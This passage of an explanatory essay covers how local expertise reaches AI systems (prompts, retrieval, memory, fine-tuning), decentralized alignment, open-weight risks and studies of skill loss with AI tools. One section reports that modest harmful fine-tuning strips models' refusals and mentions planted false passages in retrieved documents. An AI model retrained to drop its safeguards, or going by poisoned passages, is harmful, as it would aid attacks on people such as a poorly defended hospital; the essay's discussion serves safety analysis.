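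Only 232 responses were outright refusals, so most of the unjustified responses, at least 484, came from clinicians who had followed the advice partly or fully. Many clinicians may have fixed the easy part of a problem and left the rest. They may also have had reasons they never wrote down, such as a patient refusing a test, which a panel reviewing the case later could hardly take into account. A short note at the time would have made it easier to tell good reasons from bad ones.

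Outcomes are harder to use than reasons, because nobody sees what would have happened without the override. The ward manager could partly get round this by recording her doubts on nights when she thinks a nurse isn't ready but has nobody to swap him with. If those nights go no worse than similar ones, her doubts probably don't predict problems well. The comparison would need many nights and would still be imperfect, because colleagues who share her worry may watch him more closely.

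Recording reasons takes time, and tired people will soon type the same few words into every box. Staff will also keep their real reasons to themselves if they think the hospital might use the record against them.

### Thursday night with a better tool

All of these choices apply to the ward manager's roster. The program should fill most day shifts by itself. It should pass her any night that depends on a single senior nurse, even when its confidence is high, because one unrecorded absence would leave that night without cover. The program only has to identify where an emergency would do the most damage, so it can follow this rule without detecting the family emergency. She can also take back any other shift.

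For the few nights she reviews, she notes any worries about staff before she sees the program's proposal. After the morning handover, she writes that the senior nurse may have to leave at short notice and that the newly qualified nurse should not work with only one experienced colleague. This takes a minute or two, too long to repeat for every shift in the month. A language model could also ask her whether anything has changed since yesterday, though developers would have to train it to ask at useful moments.

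The program then proposes a roster and lists its sources in one line: contracts, qualifications, rest hours and the leave entered by six that morning. It also displays a note that it has no information on how individual nurses cope under pressure. She moves both nurses. The program interrupts her only if a move causes a problem, and this one leaves Saturday a nurse short. The warning has to appear while she is still making the change, because once she has telephoned the nurse who will cover Thursday, she will be reluctant to ring back.

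She finds someone for Saturday and gives a reason for each change. For the senior nurse she chooses "may be unavailable", which keeps the father's illness out of the record. For the newly qualified nurse she chooses "not ready for this shift". By the weekend, the hospital will know whether the senior nurse had to leave. It will need many more nights, including some when she doubted a nurse was ready but had nobody to swap in, to tell how often she is right about who is ready.

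## Passing local knowledge to an AI system and keeping it current

After the morning handover, the ward manager told the program that a senior nurse might have to leave at short notice. Her note was right for this Thursday but will be wrong in a few months, when the nurse is back on normal shifts. How much trouble it causes then depends on where the program stored it. A person's knowledge can reach a system built on a language model in five main ways.

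| Route | What it carries well | How soon a change takes effect | Who controls it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Current facts and rules that fit in a few sentences | At once | Whoever writes the request, within limits set by the product's maker | Someone forgets to include the fact, or to repeat it next time |
| Retrieved documents | Long policies and records | As soon as someone updates the file | Whoever maintains the files and decides who may read them | The search misses the right page or returns an old version |
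| Stored memory | Preferences and facts from earlier sessions | At once, if the system saves the right thing | The product's maker, and the user if they can see and edit the notes | A wrong or outdated note keeps coming back |
| Live interaction | Corrections and remarks that people make as they work | Within seconds | The people in the conversation | The model misunderstands, or the knowledge is lost when the session ends |
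| Fine-tuning | Patterns across many examples, including some that nobody can explain | Hours to weeks, once the examples exist | Whoever holds the weights and chooses the examples | The model keeps an old pattern after conditions change, or loses earlier abilities |

A note in the prompt lasts for one request, so the manager has to remember to repeat it. If the program saves the note to memory, she doesn't have to repeat it, but the program may keep the nurse off night shifts long after the emergency is over. A saved note should therefore carry a date and the name of whoever supplied it, and the manager should be able to find and delete it. Documents get out of date too. If the hospital changes its policy on rest hours and leaves the old version on the server, a search may return either one. The experiments with planted false passages suggest that the model will often accept whichever version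 it gets.

Fine-tuning is the wrong way to tell the system about the nurse's emergency, because the news could be out of date before the training finished and the weights would hold no separate entry to delete afterwards. Fine-tuning suits patterns that hold across many cases. Its particular danger is forgetting, because new examples change the same weights that store what the model learned earlier. Training on this year's rosters, for example, can make the model worse at things it used to do well. Engineers reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones and repeating the old tests after each update.

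### What fine-tuning adds to a good prompt

Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models. The customer supplies examples and writes the code that scores the model's answers, and Tinker runs the training. Before Tinker, a company that wanted to fine-tune a model had to hire an infrastructure team and find its own processors, according to Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026). The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* reported that the service started with models from Meta and Alibaba that were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and change them. In July 2026 Thinking Machines added its own open-weight model. In *Inkling* (2026), the company concedes that stronger models exist but recommends this one as a base for customisation.

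The company's most informative test took place at Bridgewater, a hedge fund. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses small tasks from an investor's day, such as deciding whether a news article matters to an executive. Investors find these decisions easy but can barely explain them. For example, a headline about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland counted as irrelevant, but one about his threat of new tariffs on China was highly relevant (The Decoder, *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*).

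With a basic prompt, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT judged articles correctly about half the time. Experts then wrote detailed instructions and a three-level scale that separated interesting articles from merely relevant ones, which raised accuracy to the mid-70s. The best of these models reached 78.2%, just short of the 80% the team required before it would trust a system in use. A fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen reached 84.7% and cost nearly 14 times less to run.

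Instructions that experts could write down therefore made a large difference, even though the task had seemed to depend on tacit knowledge. The fine-tuned model made about 30% fewer errors than the best of the others (an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 21.8%). That is a useful gain, but the comparison is between different models, so it does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The two companies ran the evaluation themselves, and The Decoder points out that both have an interest in the result.

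The project also had to make good use of the investors' time. Outside contractors first labelled the documents cheaply, and many of their labels were wrong. The team trained a model on these labels and used it to label the same documents again. Where the two labels differed, an investor decided. This works when the contractors' mistakes are scattered, because the model learns the general pattern and its labels differ from the mistaken ones. If the contractors had consistently marked Greenland stories as relevant, the model would have learned to do the same, and no investor would have seen the mistake.

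The right answer can also change. If a dispute over Greenland began to affect tariffs, the fine-tuned model might keep discarding the headlines until somebody relabelled examples and retrained it, whereas an analyst could change a prompt in a minute. Retraining is getting faster. In a press release, Fastino Labs (2026) claims that its automated agent produced a finance model and a healthcare model in less than ten hours each. But that agent found its own training data, so those times don't include the time experts would need to notice that conditions had changed and agree on new answers, which may take longer than the training.

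### Talking to a model while it works

In most AI products, the model takes in nothing new while it writes an answer, and it does not respond until the user has finished typing or speaking. Thinking Machines, in *Interaction Models*, argues that this turn-taking limits how much of a person's knowledge reaches the model. In May 2026 the company announced a model that works differently.

This interaction model processes sound, video and text in 200-millisecond steps, and in each step it also produces 200 milliseconds of output, which may be silence. Since it never has to wait for a turn to end, it can interrupt, speak while the user is speaking, or react to something it sees. It cannot do long reasoning at that speed, so it passes harder tasks to a second model that works in the background. The second model receives the whole conversation and sends back results as it produces them, and the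 first model brings them up at a suitable moment.

With a system like this, the ward manager could point at a name on a draft roster and say "not with him." The remark contains part of what she knows about the new nurse, and she might never bother to type it. It would help with later rosters only if the system also saved it in some form.

In the company's tests, the model responded quickly and handled interruptions well. It took 0.40 seconds on average to start its turn, compared with 0.57 for Google's fastest model in the comparison and 1.18 for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 in its quickest setting. It scored 77.8 on a test of interruptions, background speech and similar situations, where no rival scored above 54.3. On a test of following spoken instructions, it scored 43.4%, lower than the 48.5% for GPT-realtime-2.0 in its strongest reasoning mode.

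The interruption test used recorded audio, so it barely tests the company's claim that people pass on more of what they know in live conversation. Researchers could test this by giving people private information about a task, having half of them use live conversation and half a text box, and comparing how much of the information affected the final decision. They would also need to measure how much interruptions disrupt the work, since the Kenyan clinics found even written alerts hard to time well.

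Thinking Machines acknowledges that very long sessions are still difficult, that a poor connection makes the system much worse and that its larger models are too slow for this use. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* adds that processing images lightly to save time could make the model worse at fine detail such as text, which would be a drawback for anyone pointing at names on a roster.

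### Drawing out rules that experts do not state

All five routes need someone to supply the knowledge, and experts often leave out rules they follow without thinking. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding such rules. The researchers work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and their partners usually came to them with an AI system that already worked but gave generic answers.

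The method starts with one narrow task. Developers and experts agree on a shared vocabulary, collect the written rules and look for unwritten ones by talking to people and watching them work. They then sort the rules (which the researchers call constraints) by whether anyone has stated them, whether they are known in advance or arise during the work, and whether they are mandatory or flexible. They work out what information the system needs to apply each rule. Finally, they choose a form for that information, such as a searchable document, a database or a check that a program can run.

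On the ward, the legal limit on working hours is mandatory, so a program should enforce it. As Xu and colleagues note, a model may not follow a rule just because it has been given one. The manager's habit of pairing a new nurse with two experienced colleagues is flexible and could go into the instructions as guidance. She may not think to mention it until somebody asks why she rejected a roster.

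One of the three projects in the paper involved auditors who assess whether local councils in Australia are heading for financial trouble. The researchers built a first model from data on 128 councils and the auditors' past assessments, and its results exposed inconsistencies in those assessments. When the auditors reviewed them, they realised they had been combining the risk of a council running short of cash soon with the risk of it being unable to pay its way in the long run. They rewrote their criteria, and the next model's results matched their judgements more closely. An interview might not have revealed the problem, because the auditors had not noticed it themselves until a draft system gave them specific answers to object to.

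Another project dealt with a service that marks practice exams for more than 5,700 school students. The researchers talked to teachers, visited schools and found that official documents already contained part of the teachers' judgement, including definitions of exam verbs such as "analyse" and "explain". Other parts were tacit. Xu and colleagues list one example among the judgements that are hard to capture, which is that the density of specialist terms in a paragraph can show how well a student understands a concept. A program could count the terms, but students would soon learn to add more. Teachers presumably also consider whether each term belongs where it is.

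In a third project, on care plans for chronic disease, the researchers warn that knowledge can be lost after a clinician has expressed it. AI tools that write up consultations may word things differently from the clinician's own notes, and so weaken signals that matter in some cases. A system that later retrieves the AI-written notes would work from the weaker version.

These are case studies by the people who designed the method, without a comparison group. The closer agreement with the auditors is encouraging, but it came about partly because the auditors revised their criteria after seeing the first model's results. The projects do not show whether the method finds more unstated rules than a few good interviews would.

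### Whose values go into the weights

Thinking Machines also applies its argument about knowledge to values, and calls this "decentralized alignment". Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour fit human goals and values. The company argues that a few laboratories now decide AI's values for everyone, so anyone who took control of one would gain a great deal of power. It thinks the danger grows if AI does most valuable work with little human help, because governments and companies would then depend less on people and have less reason to care about them.

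The company also objects that laboratories use each model to produce training data for the next and to score the next model's answers, which passes on the earlier model's character. It wants organisations and individuals to train their own values into the weights, because it thinks prompts do not change a model deeply enough. Developers could make a central model pliable enough for a prompt to change its core behaviour, but then attackers could change it too.

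That last point is the strongest part of the case, but developers have a middle option, which is to let prompts change a model's priorities while keeping a small set of prohibitions fixed. Much of what the ward staff disagree about, such as how to share out weekend shifts, is about priorities that can be stated in a few sentences.

Thinking Machines' own demonstrations do not show clearly how much a prompt can do. In one, Inkling fine-tuned itself to avoid the letter "e", which the company says prompting alone cannot reliably achieve. This shows a limit of prompting, but for a surface property rather than a deep value. At Bridgewater, written instructions changed the models' judgements a good deal. A better test would give the same model a set of values, once by prompting and once by fine-tuning, and compare how well each version kept to them in unfamiliar situations and under pressure.

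Users who customise a model also inherit what others put into it. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from other companies' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, in the final training phase of its model Inkling. By the company's own reasoning, Inkling may have picked up some of those models' traits. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* says that the company's next model will not rely on outside data in this way. Customers who customise that model would still start from the character that Thinking Machines gave it.

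Moving control from a laboratory to a hospital also doesn't settle who within the hospital decides. If managers choose the training examples, the model will reflect their idea of a fair roster. Nurses who disagree may find that idea harder to challenge than a written rule, because they cannot read it in the model's weights.

### If users can change a model, they can change it for harm

Thinking Machines admits that the power to shape a model deeply can also be used for harm. A model's refusal to help with a cyberattack comes largely from training, so more training can undo it. Researchers have repeatedly found that a fairly small amount of fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse, and that even harmless examples can weaken it by accident. A hospital that retrained its roster assistant every month would need to repeat its safety tests each time. The Indian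 Express notes that an organisation that fine-tunes Inkling could be responsible for the resulting version.

The risk is greatest with open weights, because nobody can recall them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that open weights are the only way for users to truly own an AI, but that anyone can retrain such a model to hack. The blog's author is neutral about whether to allow open weights and doubts that they will be sustainable in the long term. He thinks the danger of open models taking over would be limited if the leading companies could align their closed models, since those are about six months ahead. That lead offers less protection against criminals, who don't need the best model to attack a badly defended hospital.

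In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages, for example by offering fine-tuning on its own platform before it publishes the weights. Before releasing its model Inkling, the company tested it, had four outside organisations test it, and fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous it could become. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. If every developer relied on this comparison alone, small increases in risk could add up to a large one. The company agrees that the comparison is not sufficient and says it also considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use.

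Thinking Machines applied the staged approach to a later model, Inkling 2 Small. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the company first offered it through Tinker in November 2026 with closed weights, and planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside safety testing was complete. A week gives testers a chance to find serious faults but is too short to learn much from ordinary use.

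A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse harmful training data and withdraw a dangerous version. But it also decides which values its customers may train into the model, a kind of control that decentralized alignment is meant to avoid. The company is looking for ways to make models safer without taking ownership away from users, including whether developers can remove specialised dangerous knowledge from a model and leave its general ability intact. It describes this as an open research question.

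### A model that learns its user's mistakes

A customised model can also do harm when everyone means well. Suppose the ward manager mistakes a quiet manner for a lack of ability. If the hospital fine-tunes the program on her decisions, the program may learn to keep quiet nurses off difficult shifts. When she sees it do this, she may take it as independent support for her view, even though the program learned the pattern from her.

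This could easily have happened in the auditors' project. Their past assessments were the obvious examples to learn from, and a model that reproduced them perfectly would also have reproduced their confusion between two kinds of risk. The accuracy figure in the Bridgewater test has a related limit, because it measures agreement with the investors' judgement and not whether the articles they called relevant led to better investments.

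Thinking Machines hopes for many AIs that disagree and learn from each other. This could stop one error from spreading to everybody, but it would not help a manager who uses only the model trained on her own decisions. The hospital could keep a general model alongside the customised one and show her where they differ. It could also train the customised model on outcomes as well as her choices, though outcomes are scarce for the shifts she prevented. Facts and preferences need different treatment. If the staff want weekends shared equally, the program should learn that from them, but the hospital can check whether quiet nurses cope worse at night.

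### Who owns what a worker teaches the system

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued that businesses using closed AI models give away knowledge through their requests, feedback and corrections, on top of the money they pay, Inc. Russia reports. The Decoder adds that a company that gives its best data to a leading AI lab risks competing with a product built on that data. The company can avoid this risk by fine-tuning an open model and keeping the weights and data to itself.

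A worker could make Nadella's complaint about her own employer. She receives a salary for doing her job, but the corrections she makes while doing it may train a system that does part of it. The company can protect itself from the laboratory by owning the weights, but this gives her no protection against the company. She therefore has the same reason as the café manager to keep what she knows to herself.

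In the Bridgewater project, a real arrangement of this kind, investors corrected disputed labels and the firm obtained a model that does some of their sorting at low cost. Thinking Machines says it wants AI that helps an organisation cultivate its people's knowledge, rather than AI that "extracts a snapshot of it". A model trained on a fixed set of investors' corrections looks much like a snapshot, unless the firm keeps asking the investors for new ones. They may still be glad to lose a tedious task and spend the time on harder decisions.

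*Schafft KI bessere Investment-Entscheidungen bei Aktien?* (finanzen.ch, 2026) reports that Greg Jensen, Bridgewater's co-chief investment officer, said in September that AI was probably still a few years from being clearly better than all the firm's people together. He also said that in one of the firm's two approaches, AI already takes the lead in investment decisions while people keep control. An investor who heard this forecast might reasonably ask what would happen to her after she had taught the system, although Jensen was talking about AI in general and his forecast does not show that anyone lost a job by correcting labels.

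People outside the company contribute too, often with less say. Willison quotes Thinking Machines' statement that its training data includes material that "may be subject to intellectual property protection", some of it from the open internet. Bridgewater could negotiate over its investors' judgements before the project began, whereas someone whose web page is in the training data may not know it is there.

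Once a worker has passed her knowledge to an AI system, how easily she can be replaced depends partly on how fast that knowledge goes out of date. Bridgewater would need its investors' corrections only once if the signs of a relevant headline stayed the same for ten years. If the signs change every month, it needs someone to keep noticing the changes, though perhaps only one person where ten used to sort the documents. The ward manager is harder to replace than most, because new nurses keep arriving and somebody has to get to know them. Even so, before the hospital trains a system on her notes, it should agree with her on what it may use them for, whether they can count against her or her staff, and what she gets in return.

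## Whether people who use AI gain or lose skill

While the hospital's system learns from the ward manager, her staff may be learning from the system or forgetting how to manage without it. Suppose her deputy will take over her job in a year and plans the rosters with the system's help until then. The ward could be well staffed all year, yet he might still be unable to draw up a roster himself.

When someone builds rosters with an AI program, it helps to separate his performance with the program, his performance without it, and his ability to judge its output. He might be slow at building a roster by hand but quick to spot a bad one. He might also approve excellent rosters all year without learning to build one or spot a bad one. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) gives the example of a marathon runner who runs faster in carbon-plated shoes but learns nothing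 from them.

Employers mostly see how people perform with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use cover very many people but mainly show them using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can show whether people form new skills, but they cover far fewer people. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

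### A mathematics tutor with and without guardrails

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest experiments, which took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics in one of three ways. Some had only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT at the time. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions from teachers to give step-by-step hints instead of answers.

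In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), each of the four 90-minute sessions began with an ordinary lesson, followed by practice problems and then an exam on the same ideas, which students took without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with only textbooks, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as that group.

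Most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, and they often copied its mistakes, so they were not judging its output well either. They mistakenly believed they had learned as much as everyone else, and students with GPT Tutor were also wrong to think they had done better than the others in the exam.

GPT Tutor therefore prevented the harm but did not improve learning. It is unclear how much the hints contributed, because the researchers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solutions. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so students who copied from them would hand in fewer wrong answers, but they might learn just as little. The experiment covered one subject at one school and measured only short-term results.

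### Programmers learning something new

Adults can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chatbot that would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

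The quiz asked participants to find errors, read code and explain concepts. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise code written by AI, so the quiz indirectly measures how well participants could judge a tool's output.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Participants without AI had run into more errors while programming and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how.

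In return, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But all 26 people in that group completed both programs, while four of the 26 in the other group ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the chatbot, and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
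|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

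The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly what people scored without AI. This suggests that people can use AI without learning less, but the participants chose how to use it. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able, and might have scored well anyway. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, random assignment supports a causal claim about the average effect of AI, but the comparison between patterns of use is only descriptive.

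The quiz also came straight after the task, so it did not measure what people would remember a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with coding agents, because people who had to write a question for the chatbot often reread the instructions and thought about the problem first.

### Doctors who already have the skill

Experienced people may lose their skills. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the video.

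In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined the records of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the margin of error for this fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It warns that trends over time, the season or a different mix of patients could explain the result.

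Workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. These totals also imply that the centres used AI in 734 of the later examinations. If they tended to use it for patients more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find.

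A later trial in Norway found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
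|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change in the less experienced doctors' performance from the first phase to the last. The doctors did better only while the tool was on, although the researchers had expected the improvement to persist. Without the adjustment, the doctors seem to have kept more than half of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, so there were probably more polyps to find.

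The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a small loss. It had few doctors, all of whom went through the phases in the same order, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations after the tool was removed. The doctors also worked for a whole phase without AI, whereas those in Poland had it for some patients and not for others. A doctor who usually has the tool may relax when it is off, even if their skill is intact.

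The experienced doctors in Norway found no more polyps with AI than without it. If experienced doctors at a hospital with similar results lost skill from using AI, the hospital would have no increase in detection to make up for the loss.

### Better work without lasting skill

AI often improves people's performance while they are using it, especially if they are beginners. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support staff resolved 15% more issues on average with an AI assistant. The less experienced staff benefited most, possibly because the assistant passed on know-how from stronger colleagues.

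That 15% measures work done with the assistant. To find out how much of the know-how staff had learned, researchers would have to look at how staff handle customers when the assistant is unavailable, for example during an outage.

In other research that Shen and Tamkin cite, people lost their gains when they no longer had AI. Wu and colleagues found that people wrote better posts and emails with AI but did no better on later tasks by themselves. Wiles and colleagues studied consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. The researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants lost their extra abilities without it.

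People in some jobs may not need to have the skills that AI supplies. A consultant who analyses data once a year has little reason to spend months learning how, provided that the AI is reliable or someone else can check the result. Losing skill matters more in jobs like the deputy's, because the program will sometimes be down and will sometimes produce a bad roster that only he is in a position to notice. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" implies that he may be least prepared for those occasions if the program usually works well.

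Employers may also want skilled people who can improve the process. Toyota, as mentioned earlier, put craftsmen back on its production line to do work that machines could do, but the example doesn't show how much the company gained.

### What the learner has to do

These studies suggest that people are more likely to learn if they attempt the task, receive reasons as well as answers, and get feedback. GPT Base let students skip the attempt, while GPT Tutor gave them hints they had to use. The colonoscopy tool marks a spot on the screen without explaining what makes it suspicious. That may be why the less experienced doctors found more polyps with it but did not learn to find more without it.

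The programmers' results complicate this explanation. The two who had the chatbot write the code first and then asked about it scored highest, so an attempt may not have to come first, though with only two people the result could easily be luck. The four who kept asking the chatbot to fix or check their code scored lowest, despite getting plenty of feedback. They relied on the chatbot to solve the problems, while the people who asked only about concepts had to use each error message to correct their code themselves. Feedback probably teaches most when the learner still has to work out what to change.

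The deputy could draft one difficult week himself each month. The program could then show where its roster differs from his, and the manager could add anything both rosters missed, such as two nurses who work badly together. This would take longer than approving the program's roster, and the ward might be slightly worse staffed that week. In return, the hospital would have a better manager next year, but it may be reluctant to make that trade if it looks only at this month's rosters.

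Nobody has shown that a single arrangement like this works in every job. Rousse and Scapini expect experts to spend less time doing the work and more time directing AI and taking responsibility for what it produces. On this view, people need not keep every old skill. But Rousse and Scapini also warn that AI may remove the junior jobs in which people acquire the judgement to direct it. They propose "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", in which novices work with AI under human mentors so that AI adds to their experience instead of replacing it.

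### From one person's learning to everyone's

When people learn less, others may also have less to learn from them. Suppose several patients on a hospital ward become confused at night after starting a new drug. A nurse works out that the evening dose is too late for one of them, and learns something about the drug that she can tell her colleagues. If an AI had immediately told her to give this patient the dose earlier, the patient would have been better off sooner, but the nurse might never have learned anything to pass on.

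*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. Acemoglu also worked on the model described earlier, which covers how AI summaries affect people's beliefs, but the two models are separate.

In this model, a good decision combines general knowledge, such as how a drug works, with knowledge of the particular case. Knowledge of the case is useless without the general knowledge needed to interpret it. The effort people make to understand their own case also adds a little to general knowledge, which the community pools and passes on. Each person's contribution is so small that it gives them no reason to work harder.

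AI provides information about the case. Write *p* for the precision of what a person already knows about it, *e* for their effort and *a* for the precision of the AI's advice. If one unit of effort adds one unit of precision, then the precision of their knowledge of the case is

*Y* = *p* + *e* + *a*

Let *X* be the precision of the community's general knowledge, *G*(*X*) the chance that a person's general estimate is close enough to be useful, and *g*(*Y*) the extra chance of getting the case right from a little more precision. In a simplified version of the model, people choose

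*e* = (*G*(*X*) × *g*(*Y*))^ε

The exponent ε measures how strongly people respond to incentives. If ε is 4, a 1% fall in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by about 4%. General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, because people who have more of it can make better use of what they find out about their case. Better AI advice makes effort less worthwhile, because people who have it already know most of what the effort would reveal.

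General knowledge also gets out of date as new drugs and diseases appear. Its precision in the next period is given by

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *ke*) + *s*

Here *k* is how much general knowledge the community gains from each unit of a typical member's effort, and *s* is how much the world changes between periods. A larger or better-connected community has a higher *k*.

### Why better advice can lead to worse decisions

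Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on what people know beforehand, long-run welfare has a single peak at a finite level of AI accuracy. The table gives an example with invented values (ε = 1, *p* = 1, *k* = 10 and *s* = 0.25), after general knowledge has settled at its long-run level.

| Precision of AI advice (*a*) | Effort (no AI = 100) | General part right | Case right | Both right |
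|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 83% | 72% | 60% |
| 1 | 44 | 76% | 85% | 65% |
| 4 | 5 | 53% | 97% | 51% |

Moderately good advice helps people get the case right more often, and this gain outweighs the loss of general knowledge. Very good advice adds less, because people were already right about most cases, while the loss of general knowledge becomes severe. Subtracting people's effort doesn't change which row is best.

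Everyone in the model behaves sensibly, and more accurate advice makes each person better off at the time. It does harm later, because people have made less effort and so left less general knowledge for those who come after them.

If ε is below 4, general knowledge settles at a single long-run level, which falls as AI gets better. If ε is above 4, general knowledge can collapse, because once it is scarce, people's effort falls faster than the effort needed to maintain it. When scarce knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to about a quarter. With ε at 2, people's actual effort falls only to about a half, so knowledge recovers. With ε at 6, it falls to about an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge shrinks further and people make even less effort.

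A community with ε above 4 can still maintain its general knowledge if it starts with enough, but more accurate AI advice raises the amount it needs. Beyond a certain accuracy, no starting amount is enough, and general knowledge eventually disappears. The AI's advice about each case is then worthless, however accurate it is.

In the model, "collapse" means that old knowledge, though still in books, stops being useful because the world keeps changing and nobody updates it. This danger is more plausible for knowledge of new drugs than for anatomy, which hardly changes.

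### How far to trust the model

The model is theoretical, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate ε for any profession. A value above 4 would mean that effort responds very strongly. They accept that compulsory training and professional standards can make effort less responsive, which is one reason to expect medicine to be more resilient than fields without such requirements.

The basic model also assumes that the AI has information about particular cases but adds nothing to general knowledge. Existing language models, by contrast, have a great deal of general knowledge but often lack the local facts of a case. If the AI has no information about the dying father, the ward manager still has a reason to find out for herself. The danger in the basic model should therefore be greatest where the relevant facts are easy to get into a computer.

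Acemoglu and colleagues consider two ways AI could add to general knowledge. It might help people pool what they learn, or it might produce new knowledge itself, as it can in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. If AI improves pooling quickly enough as its advice gets better, the general knowledge people produce need not disappear. If AI steadily produces its own knowledge, the total never falls to zero, but more accurate advice about individual cases still lowers it.

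There is some evidence that people now share less knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies showing that activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and that people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These declines fit the model, but a fall in routine questions may do little harm if people still post the difficult ones. Researchers would need to measure whether the shared answers are getting worse or going out of date.

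Acemoglu and colleagues analyse a policy of deliberately making AI advice less accurate as a remedy for the loss of general knowledge. MIT Stone Center's summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), describes a temporary ban on AI agents to rebuild that knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. The summary calls both stages necessary in general, but Acemoglu and colleagues say that a community that starts with enough knowledge can skip the ban.

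The cap on accuracy would be hard to set. In the model, the best level of accuracy for very large communities with ε above 4 is more than 80% of the level that makes collapse inevitable, which leaves little room for error. Less accurate advice would also harm people immediately, for example by leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Better pooling of knowledge avoids this harm and always improves welfare in the model. For example, a hospital could give nurses time to write up what they discover, and credit them when colleagues use it.

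### The missing older generation

Everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period. Hollis Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real communities have overlapping generations, and that older people often have different reasons for making an effort. She draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who studied how women past childbearing age help younger relatives survive. In every human population studied, roughly a third of adult women are past that age and still productive.

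Robbins argues that senior nurses, teachers and engineers can play a similar part. A senior nurse who trains students wants them to do well, and her reputation depends on it. AI advice about cases gives her no reason to stop teaching, because she does not teach to solve a case of her own. Even a few such people would keep general knowledge from falling to zero, because they would keep adding to it after novices had stopped making an effort.

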